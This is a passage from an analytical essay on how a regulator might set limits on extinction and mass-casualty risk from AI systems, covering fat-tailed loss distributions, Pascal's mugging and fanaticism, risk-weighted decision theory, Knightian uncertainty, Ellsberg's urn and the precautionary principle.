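The critics are right about the infinity, but Weitzman's point about what remains after they remove it still holds. His modest advice is that economists run the calculation with several assumptions about extreme outcomes and tell policymakers if the results differ.

### The worked case

Suppose an AI system exactly meets the million-death limit that follows from British practice, a yearly probability of 1 in 100 million. Count any event with at least a million deaths towards that limit, and suppose the probability of more than n deaths falls as n to the power −0.5:

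P(deaths exceed n) = 1/100 million × (1 million ÷ n)^0.5

An event with ten times as many deaths is then still about a third as likely. Pindyck calls a tail like this "obese" because its average is infinite unless something limits the outcome. Here the limit is the world's population, so any probability the formula gives to more than 8 billion deaths becomes the probability of extinction.

If the analyst counts every event worse than a million deaths as exactly a million, the system causes about 0.02 expected deaths a year. Expected deaths grow with the square root of the largest loss considered, so extending the range to 8 billion multiplies them by the square root of 8,000, or about 89:

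- up to 1 million deaths: 0.02 expected deaths a year
- up to 100 million deaths: 0.2
- up to 8 billion deaths: 1.8

Extinction accounts for half of the expected harm. An assessment limited to outcomes with up to a million deaths includes only about 1% of that harm.

The choice of exponent matters a great deal. In the table, the power law starts at a single death.

| Exponent | Extinction compared with an event of at least 1 million deaths | Increase in expected deaths when the range grows from 1 million to 8 billion |
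|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 89 times less likely | 89-fold |
| −1 (slope of the extended British line) | 8,000 times less likely | 1.6-fold |
| −2 (slope of the Dutch line) | 64 million times less likely | Practically none |

With an exponent of −0.5, the system's yearly extinction probability is about 1 in 9 billion. The extended British limit for extinction is 1 in 800 billion, so a system that only just meets the million-death limit has 89 times the allowed extinction risk. It would meet both limits only if its yearly chance of causing at least a million deaths were about 1 in 9 billion or less. The regulator therefore can't accept evidence about million-death events as proof that a system's extinction risk is low enough. It should require developers to estimate that risk separately and to repeat the calculation with several cut-offs, as in Nordhaus's earthquake test.

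The total also depends on whose lives count, much as Weitzman's answer depends on λ. The expected loss of 1.8 lives a year covers only people alive now. If extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, the expected loss rises to about 13 lives a year. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, it rises to about 1.1 million.

### How much of the theorem applies to AI

Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of possible catastrophes but thought climate change more worrying than any of the others. He explained why for two of them, asteroids and genetically modified crops. Astronomers know a lot about asteroid orbits and past collisions, so n is large. For the crops, he thought that millions of years of natural selection give some reason to expect artificial genes to spread poorly in the wild, so k is fairly large. Advanced AI has neither a long record of disasters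 nor a well-understood theory that limits how bad one could be, so by Weitzman's test it is among the dangers whose extreme outcomes are hardest to rule out.

The infinite loss does not arise if the regulator counts only the deaths of existing people, because at most 8 billion people can die. Weitzman classes any distribution with a maximum as thin-tailed. But the results can still change 89-fold as the regulator extends the calculation from a million deaths to that maximum.

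His point about unknown spread also holds in a weaker form. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that the exponent for AI disasters is −2 and gives 10% to −0.5. Averaged over both exponents, extinction is about 900 times less likely than an event with at least a million deaths, compared with 64 million times less likely if the exponent is certainly −2. Almost all of the averaged estimate comes from the 10% given to −0.5, and records of smaller accidents may never show which exponent holds for the most extreme events.

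Expert estimates of extinction risk from AI differ by orders of magnitude, so the highest estimates dominate their average. If one expert says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in 1 million, the average is about 1 in 20, and it would be almost the same if the second expert had said zero. Nordhaus raised a related objection to Weitzman's climate figures, which averaged the upper ends of 22 studies without regard to how much data each contained. Weitzman answered that the studies were different models, not repeated measurements of the same thing. AI forecasts also come from different models, and they have no sample sizes to weight them by. If a regulator averages them, the result depends mostly on whether it believes the most pessimistic expert.

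In Ord's unrecoverable dystopia, many people could live in misery for a very long time. The maximum of 8 billion deaths doesn't limit that loss. Millner's point about population doesn't reduce it either, because the victims stay alive.

Weitzman's argument against waiting applies more strongly to AI models that people can download than to models that run only on the developer's servers. If warning signs appear before a catastrophe, a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. For a downloadable model, the regulator therefore has to decide before release how much weight to give extreme outcomes.

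## Deciding how much weight very small probabilities deserve

An extreme outcome can dominate a calculation only if the regulator multiplies the loss by its full probability, however small. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1 trillion means an expected loss of 10,000 lives. With his highest figure, 10^54, the expected loss is 10^42 lives, and no benefit to people alive today could make up for that. Some philosophers accept this result, while others take it as proof that very small probabilities need different treatment.

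Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a dialogue in *Analysis* (volume 69, pages 443–445), is a good place to start. Sections 4 to 6 of Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argue for the opposing view.

### The mugger's offer

A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal refuses. He thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would return ten times the wallet's contents. He finds a promise of 2,000 times the contents much less credible, because the mugger probably doesn't have that much money.

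The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can give Pascal any finite number of extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep his word, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 10^18 days:

10^18 × 10^-16 − 1 = 99 days

Pascal maximises expected value and always counts twice as many happy days as twice as good, so he hands over the wallet.

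Pascal loses his wallet because the value of happy days has no upper limit, while he thinks the mugger is equally likely to deliver however many days are promised. When the mugger offered money, Pascal doubted larger offers more, which kept his wallet safe. It would be safe again if he thought every tenfold increase in the promised days made the promise at least ten times less credible, but he would need a reason to believe that for promises of every size.

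### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a problem for anyone who wants to refuse the mugger on principle. Someone on their deathbed holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of 10 years, and then keeps offering further swaps. Each one multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its current value, so each looks worth taking. The chance of getting any extra life falls to a half after about 700 swaps, 1 in 1,000 after 6,900, 1 in 1 million after 13,800 and 1 in 1 trillion after 27,600. The person accepts 50,000 swaps, which leaves a chance below 1 in 10^21, and dies that night.

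There are three ways to respond. On a reckless view, every swap is an improvement, so a minute chance of a vast gain is better than any certain good. This is essentially what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. On a timid view, at least one swap is not an improvement, so at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in probability. The third view is non-transitive: each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas do not favour this view, though they think their paradox gives it some support.

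Risk thresholds concern losses, where the choice between recklessness and timidity also arises. A reckless regulator would let any number of people die for certain to avoid a minute chance of enough additional deaths. A timid regulator would at some point accept a risk of unlimited deaths to avoid a slightly more probable risk of far fewer. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even less plausible for losses than for gains.

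If only people alive now count, the regulator hardly faces the paradox. A sequence that starts with one certain death and multiplies the deaths by ten at each step passes the world population of 8 billion at the tenth step, when the probability is still 99%. A 1 in 1 trillion chance of killing everyone amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, which is too small to outweigh much else. The paradox becomes a problem when the regulator also counts future lives, because their number has no obvious limit.

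### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson imagines a donor who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible in the far future. He admits that choosing the research seems wrong, but he argues that every theory that avoids fanaticism has consequences that are harder to believe.

His main argument is about events that nobody can affect. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* gives a simple version with small numbers. In it, one option saves one life for certain, and the other has a 1% chance of saving 101. There is also a distant planet that neither choice affects. If the risky option would succeed, the planet has no inhabitants. Otherwise it has between 1 and 100, and each number has an overall chance of 0.99%. The table adds the lives saved here to the lives on the planet.

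| Total lives | Chance with the safe option | Chance with the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.99% |
| Each number from 2 to 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 101 | 0.99% | 1% |

The risky option makes the worst total 0.01 percentage points less likely and the best total more likely by the same amount. It changes nothing else, so it is the better prospect. If the planet is irrelevant to what people should do here, the risky option must also be better without it. The argument works for any probability, however small, as long as enough lives are at stake.

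In this version the risky option pays off exactly when the planet is empty, so a cautious donor might value it as insurance. Wilkinson avoids this by using distant events that are independent of the choice, such as those in ancient Egypt. People who reject fanaticism may then have to study Egyptology before they can choose between two charities. If they avoid that, they have to rank the options one way while knowing they would rank them differently whatever they learned about Egypt.

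Kosonen shows that two of the principles behind the argument contradict each other in gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. The first is that distant uncertainty is irrelevant, and the second is that a prospect is better if it gives better odds of doing well. Wilkinson (2023) defends the argument against other recent objections in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also concludes that the intuitions against fanaticism can't hold in every case.

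Fanaticism has strange consequences of its own. In a coin-tossing game where the prize doubles with every toss until the first head, the expected value is infinite, but every possible prize is finite. A reckless player would therefore swap any prize they won for another go. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on modest further assumptions, reckless people must prefer any chance of an infinite gain to every finite one. A civilisation that thought this way could have built a utopia, but would instead keep spending almost everything on research into infinite value, even after becoming nearly certain that infinite value was impossible.

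The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes a more relaxed view in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024). He argues that if decision theory gives absurd results in such cases, people can do without it there, as they have for most of history. This is a sensible reply to the devil and the mugger, but it helps a regulator less. A limit of 1 in 1 billion lies between everyday risks and the mugger's offer, so the regulator has to decide whether decision theory still works at that probability.

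### Bounding value or ignoring small probabilities

One way to be timid is to cap how good or bad any outcome can be. Millner's utility function, which stays finite at zero consumption, is an example. A regulator might decide that no loss counts as worse than 100 billion deaths, whether extinction would prevent 10^16 future lives or 10^54.

Setting a maximum on value causes problems even in choices with ordinary probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas compare two bets on a fair coin. The first gives 10^10 happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. If 10^10 happy years is close to the maximum value, the additional happy years are worth less than avoiding the extra second of misery, so the first bet is better. They doubt even more that losses have a maximum, since another year of suffering seems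 no less bad however many came before it.

A bound also protects only people who are sure of it. Suppose a regulator gives 99% credence to the bound of 100 billion and 1% to a view that counts all 10^54 future lives, then weights the two losses by those credences. The expected loss is about 10^52 lives. Beckstead and Thomas prove more generally that people who handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility become reckless if they give any credence to a reckless theory. They say one could reasonably treat this as an objection to that approach.

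In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring small probabilities altogether, as *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recounts. Buffon, an eighteenth-century naturalist, put the cut-off at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within the day, which men of that age do not worry about. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, also recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes.

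Monton argues partly from the fact that people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of bets, but nobody lives long enough for bets with odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion to average out. Wilkinson replies that morality concerns how the whole world goes, and that the decisions of countless people average out together. This reply is weak when the bet risks extinction, because after one loss there are no more bets and nobody is left to benefit from the average.

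Any particular cut-off is hard to justify. A cut-off anywhere above 1 in 10 quadrillion would defeat Bostrom's mugger, and Buffon's cut-off of 1 in 10,000 is a trillion times higher than that. A cut-off also makes tiny differences in probability decisive. With Buffon's, a 1 in 9,999 chance of extinction counts in full, but a 1 in 10,001 chance is ignored.

The more serious objection for a regulator is that whether a risk falls below a cut-off depends on how someone divides it up (Barrington 2022, *Deontological decision theory*). A yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 is ten times Buffon's cut-off, but the same risk is only about 1 in 365,000 a day. An analyst could also split it into 1,000 separate accident scenarios of 1 in 1 million each and ignore them all. Aviation regulators avoid this by setting a limit on the total risk and then dividing it among the possible failures.

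Beckstead and Thomas propose a fix they call tail discounting. The analyst ranks outcomes from worst to best and, if the combined probability of the worst ones is below the cut-off, uses them only to break ties. This stops anyone from hiding a risk by splitting it into many scenarios, but a regulator could still assess 1,000 licences one at a time and ignore the risk from each. Cibinel argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) that any precise procedure of this kind either brings back fanatical verdicts or produces circular preferences.

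### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows caution without a cut-off or a bound. Pettigrew (2022) explains it in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* with the example of a birdwatcher called Sheila. She is sure to see 49 new species at one reserve, while at another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise sees none. The second reserve has the higher expected number, 50 rather than 49, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first. Jones's diminishing returns can't explain this choice, because Sheila enjoys every new species equally.

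In Buchak's theory, a person starts from the worst possible result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For results worth u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃:

risk-weighted value = u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

If r(p) = p, the calculation is the same as expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as 25%. The second reserve is then worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 birds, so Sheila picks the first.

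For a system with an extinction probability q, the weight on extinction is 1 − r(1 − q). With r(p) = p², that is almost exactly 2q when q is small, so this amount of caution only halves the acceptable risk. The effect is much larger with r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), which makes the weight the square root of q, so a 1 in 1 million chance of extinction counts as 1 in 1,000. Knowing only that a regulator is risk-averse therefore tells us very little about its limit. The theory also doesn't prevent fanaticism, since a large enough loss still dominates the decision if its weight is above zero.

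### Whether caution counts against preventing extinction

Pettigrew points out that extinction may not be the worst outcome. In his model, a long happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and an equally long miserable future, as bad as the happy one is good, has a probability of 1 in 10 million. Extinction this century has a probability of 1 in 100, and a middling future accounts for almost all the rest. Preventing extinction makes every future in which humanity survives slightly more likely. This clearly raises expected value, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

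Risk weighting can reverse the result. With r(p) = p^1.5, the happy future gets a weight of about 1 in 32 million and the miserable one about 1 in 7 million. Someone who would rather see 35 birds for certain than take a 50% chance of seeing 100 is slightly more cautious than this function implies, and should prefer a charity that works for a painless end to humanity over one that tries to prevent extinction. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that the model's moral assumptions are wrong, but he stays neutral himself.

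The result is sensitive to the probability he assigns to the miserable future. If that future is ten times less likely than he assumes, preventing extinction is better again with r(p) = p^1.5. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million for that future's probability.

He also argues that even people who are not cautious themselves should give extra weight to the cautious when they choose for others. For example, a climber leading a roped party should turn back if some of the others would rather do so than risk serious injury. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent better explains such cases. They see little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk, except possibly when the person choosing is an elected representative or legal proxy.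 A public regulator's role is arguably similar. But they also point out that today's choices affect who will exist, and so which attitudes to risk future people will have, and this is true of regulators' choices too. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, likewise finds no known way of combining people's attitudes to risk that works when the population depends on the choice.

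Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most practical reply is that there are better ways to avoid a miserable future, such as working against permanent totalitarianism. Almost nobody would volunteer for extinction, so attempts to hasten it would probably involve war or coercion and could make a miserable future more likely. Pettigrew's argument therefore gives the regulator a reason to extend the second limit to unrecoverable dystopias. It is a poor reason to relax the limit on extinction, since extinction would also kill 8 billion people, most of whom want to live.

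### The worked case

The licence worth $80 trillion a year is equivalent to 8 million lives at $10 million each. For each probability of extinction, the table shows how many certain deaths a year would be equally bad. It also shows the probability at which the loss equals the benefit.

| View | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, people alive now | 8 million | 8,000 | 0.008 | 1 in 1,000 |
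| Expected value, 10^16 future lives | 10 trillion | 10 billion | 10,000 | 1 in 1.25 billion |
| Expected value, 10^54 future lives | 10^51 | 10^48 | 10^42 | About 1 in 10^47 |
| Loss bounded at 100 billion lives | 100 million | 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 12,500 |
| 10^16 future lives, Buffon's cut-off | 10 trillion | 0 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p², people alive now | 16 million | 16,000 | 0.016 | 1 in 2,000 |
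| Risk-weighted, r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), people alive now | 253 million | 8 million | 8,000 | 1 in 1 million |

No view clearly supports the licence at a probability of 1 in 1,000, but every view except the one that counts 10^54 future lives supports it at 1 in 1 trillion. Most of the disagreement is about probabilities between these two.

The row with 10^54 lives would rule out almost any advanced AI system, but the same reasoning could equally require one. If a system has a 1 in 1 trillion chance of causing extinction and a 2 in 1 trillion chance of preventing it, a fanatical regulator must approve the system regardless of its other effects. The decision then depends on the difference between two probabilities that nobody can estimate.

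For the event that kills a million people, only the cut-off and the stronger risk weighting make much difference. A 1 in 1 million yearly chance of that event means one expected death a year. The weighting in the last row raises that figure to 1,000, and Buffon's rule reduces it to zero. The rule would also make the million-death limit of 1 in 100 million pointless. A regulator that wants a cut-off should choose one far below both of its limits and apply it to the combined risk from all licensed systems over many years.

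### Whether concern about AI depends on tiny probabilities

Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at one percent or more, which is far higher than the probabilities in a Pascal's mugging, though people sometimes dismiss the worry as one. Even a 1% chance over a century is about 1 in 10,000 a year, or 800,000 expected deaths a year among people alive now. Someone can doubt that estimate, but anyone who accepts it has reason to be alarmed, even if they reject fanaticism and don't count future generations.

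The contribution of one person or one system may still be very small. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* page compares this to voting, where one vote almost never decides an election but either result is a real possibility. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a less credible case, in which a stranger in a pub tries to get a free pint by appealing to the minute chance that everyday acts affect humanity's future. The AI systems the regulator licenses are more like votes, because their small risks can add up to a large one through mechanisms researchers can study.

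Whether only a fanatic would pay to meet a strict limit depends on the cost. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seatbelt against very small risks is not fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of an enormous gain. At $10 million a life, removing a 1 in 1 trillion yearly chance of extinction is worth $80,000 a year, counting only people alive now. A developer that can remove the risk for less should do so. Refusing the $80 trillion licence because of the same risk makes sense only if extinction would destroy at least 8 × 10^18 lives, which is 800 times Bostrom's figure for a billion years on Earth.

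Under a single very strict limit, the regulator would have to treat the cheap safeguard and the expensive refusal alike. It could instead set a fixed limit on extinction risk between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1 billion. Below that limit, it would require further reductions in risk only where the cost is proportionate. If the regulator trusts the estimates, it can justify a limit near 1 in 1 billion for a system this valuable only by giving nearly full weight to 10^16 future lives.

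## Choosing when no reliable probability can be given

A limit on extinction risk is useful only if someone can estimate a system's risk and compare it with the limit. For advanced AI, the most defensible estimate may be a very wide range. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether a regulator should then choose a best guess or follow a rule that needs no single probability.

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) is the text to read first, especially pages 650–661, where he presents and explains his thought experiments. Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), pages 46–56, explains when it makes sense to plan for the worst case.

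### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished "risk", which people can measure, from "uncertainty", which they cannot. In Knightian uncertainty, as the term is now used, people know the possible outcomes but have no reliable probabilities for them. Knight expected this where nobody knows the relevant frequencies, where nobody can calculate the probabilities from first principles, or where the event is unique. Extinction caused by AI meets all three conditions.

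In 1937 John Maynard Keynes gave examples of things that have no reliable probability, including the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in 20 years. He wrote of such things, "We simply do not know." He thought people cope by assuming that the future will be like the present, by trusting market prices and by copying each other, and he expected all three habits to fail when conditions change. A regulator who argues that AI is safe because no earlier technology has wiped out humanity is relying on the first habit.

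Besides the extreme case of complete uncertainty, Cass Sunstein describes bounded uncertainty, in which an analyst knows that a probability lies between, say, 10% and 20% but can't narrow it further.

### Whether choices reveal probabilities

The statistician L. J. Savage and the economist Milton Friedman thought that people's choices reveal probabilities even when the people claim to have none. Someone who would rather win $10 if it rains tomorrow than $10 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. Savage proved that if a person's choices obey certain axioms, the choices fit a single set of probabilities. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) gives the example of New Yorkers who say that nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the subway tomorrow. They still take the subway to work, so they must consider the probability negligible.

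A related argument uses bets. Suppose someone will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it doesn't. If they buy both, they pay $1.20 for tickets that together return $1, so they lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. According to the argument, a rational person avoids Dutch books by setting prices that obey the laws of probability, and these prices are the person's probabilities.

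The Dutch book argument works only if a rational person must always be willing to take one side of a bet. Someone who is unsure about the weather, and is offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, could buy at 30 cents or less, sell at 70 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. Their choices fit any probability of rain from 30% to 70%, and nobody can trap them into a certain loss, which is called a Dutch book. Ellsberg showed in his doctoral thesis that people who think in such intervals can avoid these losses. Bets on extinction have another problem, because someone who bet that it would happen could never collect.

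Phillips-Robins accepts that people can decline bets but replies that policymakers can't avoid deciding, because doing nothing is also a choice. If they choose badly, society loses, much as a gambler loses to a bookmaker. But a Dutch book guarantees a loss, whereas a wrong decision about AI turns out badly only in some futures. A single decision also reveals little about what probability a policymaker assigns. If a system's benefits justify at most a 0.1% chance of extinction, refusing to license it is consistent with any probability above 0.1%, or with having no single probability.

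### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg looked for choices that no set of probabilities could fit. He described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and each bet pays $100 if it wins.

| Bet | Wins on | Lowest possible chance | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
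| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer A to B, which implies that red is more likely than black. They also prefer D to C, which implies that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow. That can be true only if black is more likely than red, so no probabilities are consistent with both preferences.

These choices break an axiom that Savage called the sure-thing principle. A and B both pay nothing if the ball is yellow, while C and D both pay $100. Since a yellow ball makes no difference within either pair, anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

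Ellsberg put the problem to leading decision theorists and gave them time to reconsider. Some kept to the axioms, but others, including Savage himself, still broke them. Ellsberg concluded that people care about the quality of their information as well as how likely each outcome seems. He called information ambiguous if it is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, and said that large differences between people's expectations are a sign of ambiguity. By that test, forecasts of extinction from AI are highly ambiguous.

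People's dislike of ambiguity may be weaker than the example suggests. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve measured how good the known odds had to be before people were indifferent between the two kinds of bet, and found that dislike of ambiguity was only a secondary influence. Ellsberg's argument doesn't depend much on how strong the effect is in most people. He was asking what reasonable people choose on reflection, and a few people who violate Savage's axioms after careful thought are enough to challenge those axioms as requirements of reason.

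Ellsberg's result makes it hard to insist that a rational regulator must act on one probability, but it leaves open what the regulator should do instead. It doesn't show that regulators ought to be cautious, because a minority of people preferred the ambiguous bets, and Ellsberg considered that preference just as reasonable.

### Rules for a range of probabilities

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proposed that people judge each option by the least favourable probability they consider possible:

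value of an option = lowest expected utility over all probabilities in the set

This rule explains why most people choose A over B and D over C. At the least favourable probabilities for each option, A wins a third of the time and B never wins, while D wins two-thirds of the time and C wins a third. If the set contains a single probability, the rule is the same as expected utility.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from a weaker version of Savage's principle and an assumption they call uncertainty aversion. Under that assumption, a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either. For example, tossing a coin to choose between a bet on black and a bet on yellow gives exactly a 1/3 chance of winning, whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn. An AI regulator can't cancel out its ignorance in this way, because a licence brings benefits if the system is safe, but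 no matching option brings benefits if the system is dangerous.

Ellsberg's own rule is less pessimistic. It averages the result expected under the best estimate of the probabilities with the result under the least favourable probabilities, and gives the best estimate more weight the more people trust it. In Ellsberg's summary, people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than they believe.

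Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared the Nobel prize in economics, suggested in 1951 that people with no probabilities should combine the best and worst cases:

score = α × best outcome + (1 − α) × worst outcome

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures optimism. This version can't explain the choices in Ellsberg's urn, because all four bets have the same best outcome, $100, and the same worst outcome, nothing. Hurwicz's second version applies the weights to the highest and lowest expected results over a set of probabilities, and it fits the majority's choices if α is below a half.

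Hurwicz showed that ignoring everything between an option's best and worst outcomes follows from assumptions that seem harmless. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof. It assumes that a person is so ignorant that it makes no difference which scenario has which result, and that merging two scenarios with the same result changes nothing. An option that goes well in one scenario and badly in two then reduces to one good and one bad scenario, and so does an option that goes well in two and badly in one. The two options are therefore equally good, and an outcome in the middle can't matter either.

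Under the approach in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (Arrow and Hurwicz, 1977), ten scenarios in which an AI system is safe would count for no more than one. The proof shows how strange complete ignorance would be. Its assumptions also contradict each other if one adds that an option is better when it does better in one scenario and no worse in any other. The paper contrasts this approach with the much older idea of giving every scenario the same probability, but that method's answer changes if the analyst splits one scenario into two. Regulators who know anything about which scenarios are more credible are better off using a range of probabilities than either method.

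### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Under maximin, one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This is Hurwicz's rule with no weight on the best outcome. In Gardiner's example, one option leads either to $100 or to being shot, and the other leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second option without knowing any probabilities.

Maximin is absurd as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option worth 7 in one scenario and 6 in another with an option worth 15 in the first scenario and 5 in the second. Maximin requires choosing the first option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5, even if the first scenario has a 99% probability and the expected values are therefore about 7 and 15.

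The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin only in special circumstances, as part of his theory of justice. He gave three conditions:

- Probabilities are unavailable or extremely uncertain.
- The person choosing cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options could have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

Gardiner uses these conditions for a core version of the precautionary principle that is narrower than the official versions in treaties, and adds that the threat must be realistic. He thinks climate change meets all the conditions because the climate's complexity makes the damage hard to predict, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of cutting emissions. He says a reasonable case can be made that genetically modified crops meet them too, an example that Sunstein now considers badly out of date. The example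 shows that threats can look less serious as evidence accumulates, so a regulator who relies on Gardiner's principle should review its decisions regularly.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that several safety practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's single core principle of precaution does.

### Sunstein's defence of maximin

In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, chapter 5 of *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2005) wrote that regulators facing catastrophic risks without probabilities "might well do best to follow maximin". *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) adds two reasons for precaution that apply even when probabilities are available. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, and politicians put off measures that cost money now and bring benefits much later.

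In more recent work, Sunstein considers four objections to maximin. The first is that Gardiner's version is trivial, because anyone would remove a possible catastrophe if doing so meant giving up almost nothing. Sunstein thinks this objection has some force. Most disputed precautions require giving up something valuable, so the useful question is whether to follow maximin in those cases.

Economists objected to Rawls that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein replies that this assumes people have probabilities and ignore them, whereas maximin is meant for cases where they have none. He concedes that the objection can work under bounded uncertainty. If a regulator knows that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, for example, following maximin would mean ignoring that knowledge.

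Sunstein answers Friedman's claim that uncertainty doesn't exist by noting that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, yet nobody would conclude that the dogs know the true odds. This is a good reply to anyone who treats implied probabilities as knowledge, but it is less effective against Savage, who only claimed that a rational person's choices are consistent with some set of probabilities.

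The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that complete uncertainty is rare, and he largely accepts it, since regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities. But he adds that exotic cases do arise and that "we are living with some of them".

When benefits can be estimated only as a range, he recommends a break-even test. A regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion should go ahead, because it is worthwhile even at the bottom of the range. The test is inconclusive if the benefits could be either above or below the cost.

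When the test fails, Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what society would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin rules it out, but Sunstein would allow it if a $10 million loss isn't a big problem. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities. If it spends whatever is necessary to remove the first few, it may have nothing left for serious harms that are 90% likely.

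He warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. But he considers strong protective measures reasonable where the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent, and he would accept the risk of taking too many. He doesn't say how strong the measures should be, so his conclusion supports more than ordinary safety rules, but a regulator couldn't use it to decide when to refuse a licence.

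### The case for keeping to cost-benefit analysis

Phillips-Robins thinks American federal agencies should use numerical cost-benefit analysis even for extinction risks. One of the paper's examples is a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives, though experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger to millions of patients. Maximin would require rejecting the drug, which can't be right. The example is decisive against using maximin everywhere, but it includes a probability, so Gardiner's principle wouldn't apply to it.

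The paper also argues that Gardiner's requirement of a realistic threat still depends on probabilities. An acceptable chance might be 0.01% for a nuclear accident but less than 0.001% for the escape of a new pathogen from a laboratory, and a regulator can't set such thresholds without numbers. Once it has the numbers, it might as well use them in a cost-benefit analysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative from the ethicist David Resnik, who judges threats by whether they fit established science, explain the evidence and have precedents. These criteria would exclude Pascal's mugger without any arithmetic. But a regulator couldn't use them to decide how much precaution a plausible threat deserves, so Phillips-Robins is partly right.

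A practical objection to maximin is that it often can't choose between policies. No policy removes every chance of a terrible pandemic, so the worst outcome is the same whatever a government does. Likewise, no AI policy removes every chance of extinction, which could happen without AI. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule avoids this problem because it compares expected results. Under their rule, a safeguard that cuts the highest credible probability of extinction from 10% to 1% counts as a large improvement.

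Phillips-Robins accepts that people are bad at estimating unusual risks but argues that rules of thumb suffer from the same biases, so the solution is to make better estimates. Phillips-Robins also wants agencies to give a convincing argument in words whenever a calculation depends on a tiny chance of an enormous loss. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't help when careful analysts still disagree by a factor of 1,000. An agency that averages their estimates has to choose weights, which may be as arbitrary as the estimates.

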